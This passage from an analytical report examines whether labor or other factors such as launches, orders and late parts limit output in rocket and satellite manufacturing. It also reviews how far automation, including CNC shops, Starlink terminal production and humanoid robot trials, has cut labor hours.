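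A factory can go further and fully test only a sample. If a complete test takes 300 hours of labor, testing one satellite in ten reduces the average to 30 hours per satellite. This works only if the satellites are nearly identical, so that the sample represents the rest. Eccles and colleagues favor measuring the production process and dropping many of the inspections and acceptance tests once the line is running at full speed. OneWeb was more cautious and planned one to two weeks of heating and cooling after assembly.

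### Accepting some failures

Less testing means that more satellites will fail. Whether it still saves labor depends on the hours per working satellite:

hours per working satellite = hours per satellite ÷ share that work

Suppose a satellite takes 700 hours to build and 300 to test, and that 99 percent of fully tested satellites work. Each working satellite takes 1,010 hours. If the factory tests only one in ten, the average falls to 730 hours per satellite built. If only 95 percent of those satellites work, each working one takes 768 hours, 24 percent less than with full testing. The operator has to build and launch about 4 percent more satellites to get the same number in service, so reduced testing makes less sense when launches are expensive.

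For a customer with a single satellite, the same change would raise the chance of losing the whole mission from 1 percent to 5 percent. Gingiss compared the difference to flying drones. He was nervous flying a $400 model, but he took all kinds of risks with a $29 one and became a better pilot.

Operators can't tolerate every kind of failure. A flaw that all the satellites share could disable the entire network, so Eccles and colleagues consider it essential to find such flaws before production starts. A dead satellite can also remain in orbit as debris. OneWeb therefore set a higher reliability target for removing its satellites from orbit than for providing internet service, and gave each one a handle that a future recovery vehicle could grab.

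## Is today's output limited by labor?

In most cases that outsiders can check, hiring more factory workers would do little to raise output. In October 2026, Amazon had built about 600 satellites that were not yet in orbit, mainly because there weren't enough rockets to launch them. Several small-satellite factories have had more capacity than orders, and makers of military satellites have waited for parts. Labor more plausibly limits engineering work, output at some suppliers, and SpaceX's plan to build Starships much faster, but there is less evidence for these cases.

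### How to test for a labor limit

A factory's output is limited by labor if adding 10 percent more workers with the right skills would let it deliver more, even if its buildings, machines, parts deliveries, orders and launch dates stayed the same.

Whether labor limits output depends on what counts as output. A satellite plant with more workers might well finish more satellites, but they go into storage if no rocket is available. For a company building a network, satellites in orbit are the more useful measure.

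It also matters where the new workers go. A plant waiting for circuit boards gains nothing from more assemblers, but its board supplier might gain a lot from more technicians. The test only makes sense over months, because given several years, extra workers could build new launch pads and factories, and almost any limit would look like a labor limit.

Outsiders can't run this experiment, so they have to rely on signs, each of which can mislead.

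| Sign | What it suggests | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled jobs | Too few workers | Normal turnover, or hiring for next year's work |
| Heavy overtime | Too few workers | Late parts that all arrive at once |
| Fast-rising pay | Too few workers | Inflation, or competition from other industries |
| Idle machines with work waiting | Too few operators | Missing tools or repairs |
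| Finished products in storage | A limit after the factory, such as rockets | A deliberate stockpile |
| Unused factory capacity | Too few orders | Too few staff to run the plant |
| Late parts | A limit at suppliers | Suppliers that are short of workers themselves |

Idle machines would be the best evidence of a labor shortage, but outsiders rarely see them. Outsiders can more easily detect finished satellites in storage, by comparing the number a company says it has built with the number in orbit.

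### Amazon's unlaunched satellites

*Amazon builds 1,000th satellite, says space internet service is weeks away* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amazon had built 1,000 satellites by early October but had only 396 in orbit, the same number as in July. The other 600 or so are about 22 weeks of production at the plant's rate of 27 a week. A nozzle fault had grounded the Vulcan rocket, and one of Blue Origin's New Glenn rockets had exploded on its launch pad in May, so more technicians at the satellite plant would only have added to the stockpile.

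Amazon had been complaining about a shortage of launches since at least January, when it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellite networks in the US, for two more years to launch half of its first 3,232 satellites. It told the FCC that too few near-term launches were available, even though it had reserved more than 100, according to GeekWire. Only 7 of the more than 20 launches it had planned for 2025 took place. heise's *Amazon needs more time to build its Leo satellite network* lists Amazon's reasons, including bad weather, technical problems and launch companies putting government customers first. Forrester (2026), in *Amazon Leo meets FCC launch extension*, quotes Amazon's claim that it was "producing satellites considerably faster than others can launch them" and could build 30 a week.

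Amazon had an obvious interest in blaming a shortage of rockets, and not everyone believed it. Behind the Black's *Amazon asks FCC for time extension for launching its Leo constellation* suggests that the company couldn't build satellites on time. It argues that Amazon could have bought more SpaceX launches if it had been in a hurry, since SpaceX flew three for it in less than four months. Bloomberg's *Amazon Seeks FCC Extension of Satellite Deadline, Lacks Rockets* (2026) notes that the request also cited "manufacturing disruptions." At least some of these were probably at the rocket makers rather than at Amazon, because a fragment of the request quoted by Behind the Black mentions fairings (the covers that protect a rocket's cargo) and solid rocket boosters.

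Satellite production could have limited Amazon's launches in 2025. Amazon had about 180 satellites in orbit at the end of January 2026 after seven launches, or roughly 26 per launch. Twenty launches would have needed more than 500 satellites. The plant had taken six months to make its first 27 and may not have had 500 ready by the end of 2025.

Production in 2026 also seems to have run below the 30 satellites a week Amazon described to the FCC. If 180 satellites were already in orbit at the end of January, the company built at most 820 of its first 1,000 over the next 36 weeks, or about 23 a week. Amazon adjusts its output to the supply of rockets, which could explain the difference, but the company could also have had trouble reaching the higher rate.

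By October, though, the stockpile was large enough to show that satellite production was no longer delaying the network. Amazon also had a regulatory reason to keep building satellites, even if it couldn't launch them yet. The FCC waived the July 2026 deadline, but satellites launched after it must avoid interfering with Starlink. According to Stanciuc, the FCC will lift that restriction from October 2027 if Amazon proves that it has built the necessary hardware and booked the launches.

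More labor at the rocket companies might have shortened the delays after failures, because engineers have to find the cause of a nozzle fault and construction crews have to repair a damaged pad. But much of the delay comes from working out what went wrong, changing the hardware and testing it again, and doubling the staff wouldn't halve that time.

Rockets could easily remain the limit on Amazon's network, even as the company spends heavily on both rockets and satellites. In December, Amazon (2026) announced that it had bought another 120 New Glenn launches, enough for more than 5,000 satellites, with flights starting in 2029. The deal includes launch and manufacturing infrastructure dedicated to Amazon's network. If the new Seattle factory brings Amazon's capacity to 90 satellites a week, the company could build 5,000 in just over a year. Launching them at the same pace, at about 42 per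 rocket, would take more than two New Glenn flights a week. The new satellites will be larger and probably slower to build, which would reduce the launch rate needed to keep up.

### Starlink's launches keep pace with its factory

SpaceX launches its own satellites, so it can match production to its launch rate. In early 2026 the two were nearly equal. SpaceX says its Redmond plant built about 70 satellites a week from December to April. *SpaceX* (Forrester, 2026) reports 865 launched between January 1 and March 27, also about 70 a week.

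Launches then slowed. *SpaceX is on track for record-setting Starlink deployments* (2026) gives the astronomer Jonathan McDowell's count of 1,589 Starlink satellites launched in the first half of the year. Subtracting the first 865 leaves 724 for the next three months.

| Period | Launched per week (calculated) | Built per week (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 61 | Not reported |
| January 1 to March 27, 2026 | 70 | About 70 |
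| March 28 to June 30, 2026 | 53 | About 70 in April |

If Redmond kept up its rate through June, it built about 1,810 satellites in six months, 220 more than SpaceX launched. Quilty Space estimates a higher rate, about 340 a month (Forrester 2026, in *Analyst*), which would make the surplus about 450. Either surplus would suggest that launches had become a tighter limit than production. But the plant may have slowed after April, and some of its output may be military satellites that don't appear in the Starlink count.

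Extra workers at Redmond would therefore have achieved little without more launches. A Falcon 9 carries about 29 satellites, so if the plant built 10 percent more, or seven more a week, SpaceX would need 13 more launches a year, each with a new upper stage. At the 6,000 to 18,000 hours per stage estimated earlier, building those stages would occupy about 40 to 120 people for a year. SpaceX has 22,000 employees and could surely find that many if upper stages were the only constraint. Launch pads, recovery ships, booster turnaround or SpaceX's own plans are more likely reasons for the current pace.

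One of those plans is to move to bigger satellites. SpaceX's Falcon rockets can't deploy its next generation of internet satellites, the V3, or its new satellites for mobile phones. Both have to wait for Starship, no matter how many people SpaceX hires in Redmond.

### Starship's limits today and at higher rates

SpaceX told investors in 2026 that reaching its planned Starship launch rate would require more land and launch sites, more vehicles and Raptor engines, new propellant plants, enough electricity, and approvals from regulators, particularly the Federal Aviation Administration. More factory workers would directly help with only the vehicles and engines. SpaceX didn't rank these needs, so the list doesn't show which would limit launches first.

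SpaceX currently seems to have more ships than it can use, judging by the inventory at its Texas factory. Engines don't seem to be in short supply either. Building twelve ships and six boosters a year takes 270 Raptors (six per ship and 33 per booster). SpaceX's 2022 rate of about one engine a day would cover that, though it may not have kept up that rate with the current version of the engine.

The number of launches that regulators allow doesn't seem to limit output yet either. SpaceX has permission for 25 launches a year from its Texas site, about twice the number of ships it builds in a year. Investigations may limit output more. After several test flights, including the 12th, the FAA required SpaceX to investigate what had gone wrong before flying again.

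The main limit on output today is probably the cycle of flying a rocket, finding problems and changing the design. More welders wouldn't shorten that cycle much, and SpaceX might scrap the extra ships they built if the design changed again. More engineers might help. A lack of floor space could also keep SpaceX from adding workers, at least until it finishes the Gigabay.

Labor could well become a limit if SpaceX built 100 ships a year, though only one of several. At today's estimated 220,000 to 440,000 hours per ship, that output would take 11,000 to 22,000 full-time workers, up to the size of SpaceX's entire staff. SpaceX would have to cut the hours per ship substantially or hire thousands of people.

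### Factories with too few orders

Up to early 2022, OneWeb's Florida plant averaged about a third of its design rate of ten satellites a week. OneWeb's bankruptcy probably explains much of the gap, and early production problems may have contributed. A shortage of technicians seems unlikely to be the main reason.

A factory that depends on one constellation also needs new customers once it has built that constellation's satellites. According to Via Satellite's *Manufacturing’s Field of Dreams* (2023), other buyers of Airbus's OneWeb design include the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the satellite operator Loft Orbital. Airbus also offers a larger version, which it was supplying to Northrop Grumman for a military network.

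Other small-satellite makers were in a similar position. Alexandre Najjar, an analyst at the consulting firm Euroconsult, told Via Satellite that some factories had been open for a few years without winning the contracts they needed. He expected failures and mergers. Operators tend to buy a whole constellation from one supplier, so a factory can easily end up full or nearly empty. Euroconsult expected Starlink and the Chinese network Guowang to account for more than half of the demand for small satellites, and neither was going to buy from independent factories.

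Manufacturers were more optimistic. Marc Bell, then head of the satellite maker Terran Orbital, called demand "enormous," and his company had just won a $2.4 billion contract. But even strong demand may not fill the factories companies have planned. York Space Systems raised money in 2022 to help it build more than 750 satellites a year. Its main customer, the Space Development Agency (SDA), had ordered 447 satellites from all its suppliers in its first three rounds of contracts. York's planned factory could have built them all in about seven months.

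That kind of capacity is usually only floor space and equipment, since companies don't pay technicians to wait for orders. If York suddenly won a contract for 750 satellites, it would have to hire, and labor might then limit its output for a while.

The order sizes come from *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The report also shows how few satellites the Pentagon used to buy. The Defense Support Program, which watches for missile launches, launched its first satellite in 1970 and had just over 20 in all. Its successor, the Space Based Infrared System, had 10 satellites and sensors, some of them mounted on other spacecraft. The next system will have four satellites. Extra workers might deliver such satellites sooner, but the total would rise only if the Pentagon ordered more.

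It is harder to tell whether labor limits production of the RS-25 engine. L3Harris was still short of its production goal in late 2025, partly because of the labor-heavy nozzle. Extra workers might have helped, but large nozzles also need space and special equipment. NASA also wouldn't have much use for more engines, because leftover Shuttle engines cover the first four flights of its Moon rocket.

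Small orders can also create a labor problem. If a contractor builds four satellites and then waits years for the next contract, its technicians lose practice or leave. SDA is trying to avoid this by awarding contracts every two years, but a company that misses a round can still fall behind. One contractor told GAO that it wouldn't have bid again if it had lost the second full round, because it would have been too far behind on the learning curve to build as many satellites as SDA wanted later.

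### Late parts and unplanned engineering

SDA's orders are large enough, but parts for its satellites arrive late. Lockheed Martin launched 21 of the satellites in October 2025 with three laser communication terminals each instead of the planned four, according to *Optical terminals still a bottleneck in Pentagons proliferated constellation*. The satellites use these terminals to pass data to each other. Lockheed Martin needed 84 terminals and flew 63, including 42 from the German company Tesat-Spacecom.

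Lockheed Martin couldn't have fixed the shortage by adding assembly workers, because the terminals hadn't arrived. The launch went ahead because the satellites could still work with fewer links. A count of finished satellites would miss this supply limit, since the customer got all 21 satellites but a quarter fewer terminals.

Earlier satellites had similar trouble. Via Satellite's *Pentagon Says SDA Meeting Minimum Viable Product, But GAO Notes Problems* (2025) reports that pandemic-era shortages of parts such as electronic boards slowed SDA. DefenseScoop (2025) reports that supply problems delayed the launch of the agency's first demonstration satellites, and with it the laser tests. Buying from several companies spreads the work, but GAO warned that it also complicates the program because one company's terminals have to connect with another's. The Pentagon's encryption requirements didn't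 support the highest data rates, which affected how well the lasers performed rather than how many satellites contractors could build.

It isn't clear whether the terminal makers were short of workers. A terminal has to point a narrow beam very accurately at another moving satellite, so a supplier might lack people who can align the optics. It might equally lack test equipment or parts from its own suppliers, and the satellite maker would see the same late delivery in each case.

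The same uncertainty applies to castings, forgings and solid rocket motors. A foundry could be short of furnaces, inspection equipment or experienced metalworkers. SpaceX has told investors that it depends on a limited number of qualified vendors for some critical products, that approving new ones takes time, and that late or faulty deliveries have affected production in the past. This suggests that suppliers can limit output even at a company that makes most of its own parts, but it doesn't show what limits the suppliers.

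The better evidence that labor limits SDA's contractors concerns engineers. SDA planned to save time by using commercial satellite designs, but GAO found these needed significant unplanned work to meet military requirements. One contractor began with flight software at level 4 on a nine-level scale of technical readiness, meaning engineers had tested its components only in a laboratory. The contractor planned to reach level 6 by a major design review but didn't, so its staff had to do extra work.

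SDA hired Raytheon in February 2023 to build seven missile-tracking satellites, and by the end of the year Raytheon had asked to end the contract. Its representatives told GAO that they had underestimated the software needed, including the software that lets a satellite operate on its own when it loses contact with the ground, and that they didn't think they could finish it and still meet the launch schedule. In early 2024, SDA agreed to remove the seven satellites from the contract.

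This looks like a limit on support labor rather than touch labor. Raytheon would have needed more engineering hours than it could fit into the schedule. More engineers might have rescued the project, although people who join a complicated software project late need time to understand it, and Raytheon already employed many engineers elsewhere. The company also had the option of finishing late, so the fixed schedule was part of the problem.

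### Evidence that workers are scarce

SpaceX gives some direct evidence of a labor shortage. It told investors that a tight labor market had made it harder to recruit qualified people, including engineers, particularly for its AI business. The statement doesn't mention welders or satellite technicians. SpaceX also listed the availability of labor among many possible causes of project delays, but this is much weaker evidence because companies selling shares have a legal incentive to mention every risk they can think of.

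Expansion plans at Amazon and SpaceX show that growing companies still need people. Amazon is also spending nearly $2 billion on its new Washington sites, or about $1.4 million for each of the 1,400 jobs there. Some of that pays for a research campus, so the per-job figure isn't the cost of a factory job, but it suggests that Amazon needs buildings and equipment as well as workers. If Amazon had plenty of unused floor space and lacked only people, it could expand much more cheaply by raising pay.

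Industry groups often cite surveys of unfilled jobs as evidence of a labor shortage. The effect on output depends on which jobs are empty. If 5 to 10 percent of a plant's jobs are unfilled, spread evenly across the factory, filling them all would increase its labor by 5 to 11 percent. Output couldn't rise by much more than that, and it would rise by less if something else also limited production.

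A few missing specialists can reduce output by a much larger percentage than the share of jobs left empty. When the hypothetical engine plant lost two of its ten weld inspectors, output fell by 20 percent, even though only 0.4 percent of its 500 jobs were empty. This is probably the most plausible form of labor limit in aerospace, where some jobs need certificates, security clearances or years of practice. It would be almost invisible from outside, and an average vacancy rate would hide it.

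A shortage of skilled trades could also exist without limiting output today. A company may struggle to replace an experienced machinist and still have enough machinists for its current orders. Retirements could make it harder to keep enough of them later, but the share of older workers fell in the decade to 2024, so plants have evidently attracted younger people. Plants may still be short of experience, since a new recruit can't immediately replace someone who has done the job for 30 years.

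Strikes are weaker evidence than they appear. If a rocket factory stops when its machinists walk out, that proves it needs machinists, but not that it would build more rockets with extra ones. Similarly, a power cut would stop almost any factory, even one with far more electricity available than it normally uses.

Overtime would be more informative if companies reported it by job. Regular overtime at one step, with work piling up in front of it, would point to a labor limit there, but overtime across a whole plant just before a launch could instead mean that parts came late.

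### The main limit in each case

The cases are too few and too different to support an industry-wide percentage. The evidence ratings below are judgments. "More workers" means more people at the factory that makes the product, unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Case | Main limit | Would more workers raise output? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Leo, 2025 | Rockets, possibly satellites too | Possibly | Weak; Amazon's account and its critic's both fit the numbers |
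| Amazon Leo, October 2026 | Rockets | No, only the stockpile would grow | Strong; about 600 satellites not in orbit |
| Current Starlink satellites, first half of 2026 | Probably launches | Little, without more launches | Moderate; launches matched production, then slowed |
| Starlink V3 | No rocket yet in service that can deploy it | No | Strong; stated by SpaceX |
| Starship, 2026 | Probably flight testing and redesign | Little from factory workers; perhaps some from engineers | Moderate; ships in storage, but no official account of the cause |
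| Starship at 100 ships a year | Several, including labor, launch sites and propellant | Yes, but not enough alone | Moderate on the need for labor; weak on which limit comes first |
| OneWeb's Florida plant, 2019–2022 | Probably the customer's finances | Probably not much | Moderate; output about a third of capacity |
| Other small-satellite factories, 2023 | Orders | No | Moderate; an analyst's account and York's planned capacity |
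| Older missile-warning satellites | Size of government orders | Not the total, though delivery might be faster | Strong |
| RS-25 | Slow components, with little demand for more engines | Possibly | Weak |
| SDA satellites | Late parts and unplanned engineering | Not from assemblers; possibly from engineers | Strong on late parts; moderate on engineering |
| Suppliers of laser terminals, castings and forgings | Unknown | Possibly, at the suppliers | Weak |

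## What has automation achieved so far in these factories?

Machines do much of the welding, metal cutting and circuit-board work in rocket and satellite factories, and software now runs many of the tests. But companies rarely publish how many hours of labor this saves. Most of the figures they do publish are promotional, and some measure calendar days rather than hours of work. The best evidence of what automation can achieve at high volume comes from SpaceX's Starlink terminals, which are simpler than rockets or satellites and each take about 35 minutes of labor at the company's main terminal plant.

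### Welding, tiles and 3D printing

Robots weld Starship's steel rings and parts of its nosecone, and another robot welds the RS-25's nozzle. Neither SpaceX nor L3Harris seems to have published the hours saved. The savings may be smaller than expected because welding is quick. The Shuttle's external tank had about 700 feet of friction stir welds. At an assumed six inches a minute, a machine would finish them in about 23 hours, but building each tank took at least 120,000 hours of labor. People still have to trim the parts to fit, clamp them and inspect the seam. A robot helps with this only indirectly, since more consistent welds need fewer repairs.

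The same is probably true of Starship's heat-shield tiles, which SpaceX makes at a Florida plant it calls the Bakery and installs partly by machine. If a ship has about 18,000 tiles and a technician needs ten minutes for each, installing them by hand takes 3,000 hours, only about 1 percent of the labor estimated earlier for a ship. Automation would matter more if ships flew often and crews had to replace damaged tiles after each flight.

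3D printing was supposed to save much more. Relativity Space, a California startup founded in 2015, planned to print almost an entire rocket, which would have replaced thousands of separate parts and most of the special tooling. Printed parts made up about 85 percent of the mass of its first rocket, Terran 1. The rocket flew once, in March 2023. Its structure survived the most stressful part of the climb, but an engine problem in the upper stage kept it from reaching orbit.

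Relativity retired Terran 1 a few weeks later to concentrate on a much larger rocket, Terran R. It decided to make the straight sections of Terran R's tanks from conventional aluminum to get the rocket to market sooner.

Printing suits tanks poorly because it is slow, even when it saves labor. Suppose, for illustration, that a plain tank section weighs 1,000 kilograms and a printer lays down 5 kilograms of metal an hour. Each section takes 200 hours to print, so one printer running nonstop can make about 44 a year. If workers spend only 20 hours tending the printer per section, compared with 100 hours rolling and welding sheet metal, printing saves 80 percent of the labor. The factory might still choose sheet metal because a crew could finish a section in a few days. Printing makes more sense for small, complicated parts such as injectors, where it can replace many separate pieces and the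 joints between them.

### Automated machine shops

Rocket engines and satellites contain many precisely machined metal parts, and computer-controlled (CNC) machines already cut them. People write the cutting programs, clamp the metal in place, watch for problems and measure the finished parts. Fortune (2025) describes CNC operation as one of the largest skill shortages in US manufacturing.

Hadrian, founded in 2020, wants to automate most of this. Its software turns old drawings into digital plans, schedules the machines and helps inspect the parts. In *How startup Hadrian plans to take over the defense manufacturing world* (Breaking Defense, 2024), the company said its workers could run machines for "four times the uptime with 10 percent of the labor normally required." It also claimed to make parts ten times faster than competitors at half the cost.

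These are company claims, and the labor figure is ambiguous. It could mean that Hadrian uses 10 percent of the usual labor for each part, a 90 percent saving, or that it uses 10 percent of the usual staff on a machine that runs four times as long, which would cut labor per machine hour by a factor of 40. Chris Power, Hadrian's chief executive, made a more modest claim in a 2024 interview summarized by Buteau, saying that one worker could supervise about four to six machines, compared with one expert per machine elsewhere. That would cut the labor of running the machines by 75 to 83 percent, but it leaves out the people who program them and plan the work.

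The cost claim at least fits the first reading. With nothing else changed, a 90 percent cut in labor would halve total cost if labor had been about 56 percent of it. That is close to the earlier rough estimate that labor, including suppliers' labor, makes up about half the price of a rocket or satellite. But Power wouldn't detail which defense parts Hadrian had made, so outsiders can't compare its hours with another shop's.

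Hadrian was small when it made these claims, with $3 million of revenue in 2023. By August 2026, it had just under 3 million square feet across four sites and a valuation of $7.87 billion, according to The Robot Report's *Hadrian raises $1.37B to accelerate U.S. defense, aerospace manufacturing* (2026). Investors evidently believe in the method, but neither floor space nor valuation measures output per worker.

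Hadrian's job advertisements show some of the work it hasn't automated. *CAM Programmer* advertises a job writing cutting programs for highly complex parts with tight tolerances. *CMM Programmer* advertises a job writing and debugging programs for the machines that measure finished parts, and designing the fixtures that hold those parts. Some of these people also help develop the automation, so the jobs may shrink as it improves.

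Hadrian also says in *The Future of American Production* that it can train factory technicians in 30 days or less. If that's true, it could matter as much as the hours saved, because a shop that can now grow only by finding experienced machinists would be able to hire almost anyone.

### Circuit boards, solar arrays and wiring

Electronics plants everywhere use machines to etch copper circuits onto boards, place components and solder them. SpaceX has brought much of this work in-house. Starlink's *Progress 2025* (2025) reports that the company's circuit-board factory in Bastrop, Texas, quadrupled its output in a year. Total employment at the site rose only about 30 percent over roughly the same period, from just over 1,000 to more than 1,300. Board output per worker probably rose a lot, but SpaceX doesn't say how many of the site's employees make boards, and it was also adding a million square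 feet of floor space.

Automation of solar array production is harder to judge. Lockheed Martin's *Accelerating Like Never Before* (2025), a promotional article about its small-satellite factory in Colorado, includes a picture of an automated arm for making the arrays but gives no output or staffing figures. At Amazon's satellite factory, people still assemble the arrays.

Wiring remains mostly manual. Machines can cut, strip and label wires, but technicians usually route the bundles through the vehicle and plug them in. Using fewer wires, as with Raptor 3, has probably saved more labor so far than automating the wiring.

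### Satellite assembly, testing and paperwork

Lockheed Martin says its Colorado factory can build the mechanical structure of a satellite in seven days, and that one operator can join the satellite's body to its payload in minutes. The company doesn't say how many people work on a satellite during those seven days, or how many hours it takes to prepare for the join.

Its most striking claim is that the first round of tests takes a day, compared with a month before. Engineers wrote scripts that run one test after another, retry after errors and send reports to staff who have gone home. One software-loading procedure went from 325 steps to one. A technician who once carried out each step could presumably do other work while the script runs.

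Part of the improvement came from testing less. A Lockheed Martin manager says the team focuses on the most important tests and on what makes sense for the whole fleet. Running scripts overnight also removes waiting time, so a thirtyfold cut in calendar time could mean a much smaller cut in labor. The factory has room to build 180 satellites a year, but faster testing can't make up for missing parts, and the 21 satellites it launched in October 2025 lacked laser terminals.

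Simple tools can save labor too. In an interview with White for Federal News Network, Tina Ghatore, who ran the North American arm of the satellite maker Aerospacelab, described the benefit of replacing hand tools with powered ones that measure how tightly they fasten each bolt. Ghatore planned to build two satellites a week on a single shift in California and thought, as OneWeb's managers had already concluded, that an efficient plant didn't need robots for everything.

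Suppose that, for the earlier example of a satellite with 1,000 bolts, a powered tool cut installation from three minutes per bolt to two and recorded the result automatically. The work would drop from 100 hours to 67 without the use of robots.

Chinese satellite makers have been more willing to publish productivity gains. In 2021, the state-owned contractor CASIC opened an automated plant in Wuhan designed to build 240 small satellites a year, and claimed the plant raised production efficiency by more than 40 percent. If that means output per worker, labor per satellite fell by about 29 percent. If it means output per day, the saving could be larger or smaller. Simpler designs and larger orders have reduced labor by much more than 29 percent.

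| Task | What machines or software do | Examples | Published saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding | Make long, regular seams | Starship, RS-25 nozzle | No labor figure |
| Machining | Cut parts, plan and schedule work | Hadrian | 90% of labor (company claim) |
| 3D printing | Build complicated parts as one piece | RS-25, Terran 1 | No labor figure |
| Heat-shield tiles | Install tiles | Starship | No labor figure |
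| Circuit boards | Etch boards, place and solder components | SpaceX at Bastrop | Output quadrupled; hours not given |
| Solar arrays | Handle parts with a robotic arm | Lockheed Martin | No labor figure |
| Wiring | Cut, strip and label wires | Common in electronics plants | No labor figure |
| Final assembly | Tighten and measure bolts | Aerospacelab | "A lot of time," with no number |
| Inspection | Measure parts automatically | Hadrian | No separate figure |
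| Testing | Run tests in sequence, retry after errors | Lockheed Martin | One month to one day (company claim; calendar time) |
| Paperwork | Write test reports | Lockheed Martin | No labor figure |

Few published figures show savings in actual labor hours. One is for the RS-25 nozzle, where the hours spent stacking tubes fell by half, but there is no indication that robots did the stacking.

### Starlink terminals

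SpaceX's Bastrop factory makes Starlink kits, each containing an antenna and a router. In a SpaceX video quoted in Tesla Oracle's *SpaceX Bastrop factory ramps up Starlink production to 70,000 kits per week*, Alexandra Noe, the company's senior director of Starlink production, said the plant had gone from nothing to 70,000 kits a week and "over a thousand" employees in less than two years. Starlink's *Progress 2024* (2024) confirms the production rate.

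1,000 workers × 40 hours ÷ 70,000 kits = 0.57 hours per kit

That is about 34 minutes, counting everyone at the site, including engineers and warehouse staff. Longer shifts or a larger workforce would raise it, to 51 minutes at 50 hours a week and 1,200 workers.

The plant does a large share of the work itself. Dossett (2025) reports in *Watch how SpaceX makes 15,000 Starlink satellite internet kits a day* that plastic pellets and raw aluminum come in and finished kits go out, with automated equipment along parts of the line. The estimate still excludes the labor that goes into purchased chips and any parts SpaceX makes elsewhere.

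A later estimate is less certain because SpaceX stopped giving a separate rate for Bastrop. By the end of 2025, the site had more than 1,300 jobs, and SpaceX could make 170,000 kits a week across the United States. A year earlier, Bastrop had made 70,000 of the national total of 110,000. If its share stayed the same, each kit took about 29 minutes of labor. If Bastrop made every kit, the figure would be 18 minutes, the lowest these numbers allow.

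A Starlink satellite takes an estimated 570 to 1,140 hours of labor to build, or 1,000 to 2,000 times as much as a kit. Much of the difference is due to size. The version SpaceX began launching in 2025 weighs about 575 kilograms, so it takes one to two hours of labor per kilogram. If a kit weighs 4 kilograms, it takes about 0.14 hours per kilogram. The satellite then needs roughly 7 to 14 times as much labor per kilogram as the kit.

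Volume could explain most of the rest. SpaceX was making 1,000 times as many kits a week at Bastrop as satellites at Redmond. That is about ten doublings, and if labor per unit falls by 15 to 20 percent with each doubling, it ends up at a fifth to a ninth of its original level. Automation is one of the ways a factory achieves those reductions, so machines may still have contributed substantially. But the calculation suggests that SpaceX couldn't get the same result by installing Bastrop's equipment in a plant that makes 70 units a week.

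Terminals are also easier to make. They are nearly identical, nobody has to certify them to survive a launch, and SpaceX can mail a customer a replacement if one fails.

### Why SpaceX automates last

Elon Musk described SpaceX's approach to manufacturing in a 2021 factory tour with the YouTube channel Everyday Astronaut. It has five steps, which engineers should follow in order:

1. Question every requirement, including those from clever people.
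2. Delete unnecessary parts and steps.
3. Simplify what's left.
4. Speed it up.
5. Automate it.

Musk said he had often made the mistake of going through the list backward. The best-known case is Tesla's Model 3. Musk wanted to build 5,000 a week by the end of 2017, but Tesla installed so many robots and conveyors that the line kept stopping. Musk called the excessive automation a mistake and wrote that "humans are underrated." Tesla reached the target in the middle of 2018, after tearing out a complicated conveyor system and setting up another assembly line in a tent, where people did more of the work.

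One robot on Tesla's battery line glued fiberglass mats onto each battery pack. Musk worked on fixing the robot, then on making it faster, before asking what the mats were for. The battery team thought they reduced noise, while the noise team thought they prevented fires. Tests with and without the mats found no audible difference, so Tesla removed the mats and no longer needed the robot.

The story strongly supports deleting steps first. It is weaker evidence about automation in general, because Tesla kept using hundreds of robots to weld car bodies, where the parts are rigid and always arrive in the same position. Tesla was also launching a new car on a very tight schedule, which would have caused trouble with any production method. Most of the account comes from Musk, who tells it as a lesson.

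SpaceX seems to follow the rule of automating last at least some of the time. Its 2024 Starlink kit dropped the motors that had pointed the antenna, so customers aim the antenna themselves and nobody has to make, install or test a motor. Robotic welding became standard on Starship only with the third version. Automation can still come early in a plant's life, since the Bastrop plant had automated equipment within two years of opening.

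Companies that build few units also have a financial reason to put off buying fixed robots. Suppose a robot costs $500,000 to buy, program and qualify, and saves eight hours of labor per unit at $100 an hour. It pays for itself after 625 units. That takes nine weeks at 70 satellites a week, almost four years for the Falcon 9 upper stage at 165 a year, and more than 150 years for the RS-25 at four a year. If engineers change the design before then, the company loses money. These long payback times are probably a large part of the reason the older contractors have automated so little.

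A robot that could learn many jobs would change this calculation, because a factory could spread its cost over dozens of tasks and give it new instructions when the design changed. Even with such a robot, it would make sense to delete the mats first.

### What factory robots can do in late 2026

Most of the published trials of general-purpose robots come from car, electronics and clothing factories. The longest well-documented one took place at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where humanoids from the startup Figure loaded sheet metal into a welding machine. People do this kind of machine loading at many automated stations. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the humanoids ran for more than 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that there were two humanoids and that a conventional robotic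 arm did the welding.

The trial began more modestly than Figure suggested. In early 2025, Figure's chief executive described a fleet of robots performing "end-to-end operations." BMW told Fortune (2025) that a single robot had practiced outside production hours until March, then moved into live production to do the same limited task.

Figure's goals, as listed in heise online's *Humanoid robot Figure 02 helps build over 30,000 BMW X3s*, were an 84-second cycle with 37 seconds for loading, correct placement of more than 99 percent of parts, and no human intervention. Based on the totals, the robots loaded about 72 parts an hour, or three for each car. At one car every 84 seconds, they would have loaded 129 an hour, so they averaged roughly 56 percent of the target pace. Pauses in the production line or early testing could account for the difference. BMW was satisfied enough to continue and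 planned to use Figure's next model to sort parts into the order in which the assembly line uses them.

Chinese companies report faster results on some narrow tasks. In Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026), the robot maker PIABOT claims that its G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics plant without an error, or one every 12.6 seconds. On another line, a G2 cut threads into holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. At that pace, it would produce about 40 percent more per hour.

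One shift of 2,283 tasks without a mistake is limited evidence of a robot's reliability. A robot that averaged one mistake in every 760 tasks would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing that many without any. A satellite can require thousands of separate operations, so that error rate would leave several mistakes in each one for inspectors to find.

Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, says its robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97 percent of the time, but only for one type of product and fabric. Its chief executive told 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) that the humanoid worked at 20 to 30 percent of a person's speed and needed different hands for different tasks. If it ran 24 hours a day, it would still do 60 to 90 percent of one person's work in an eight-hour shift.

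People were also still faster than the humanoid robots that carmakers were trying out in August 2026, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

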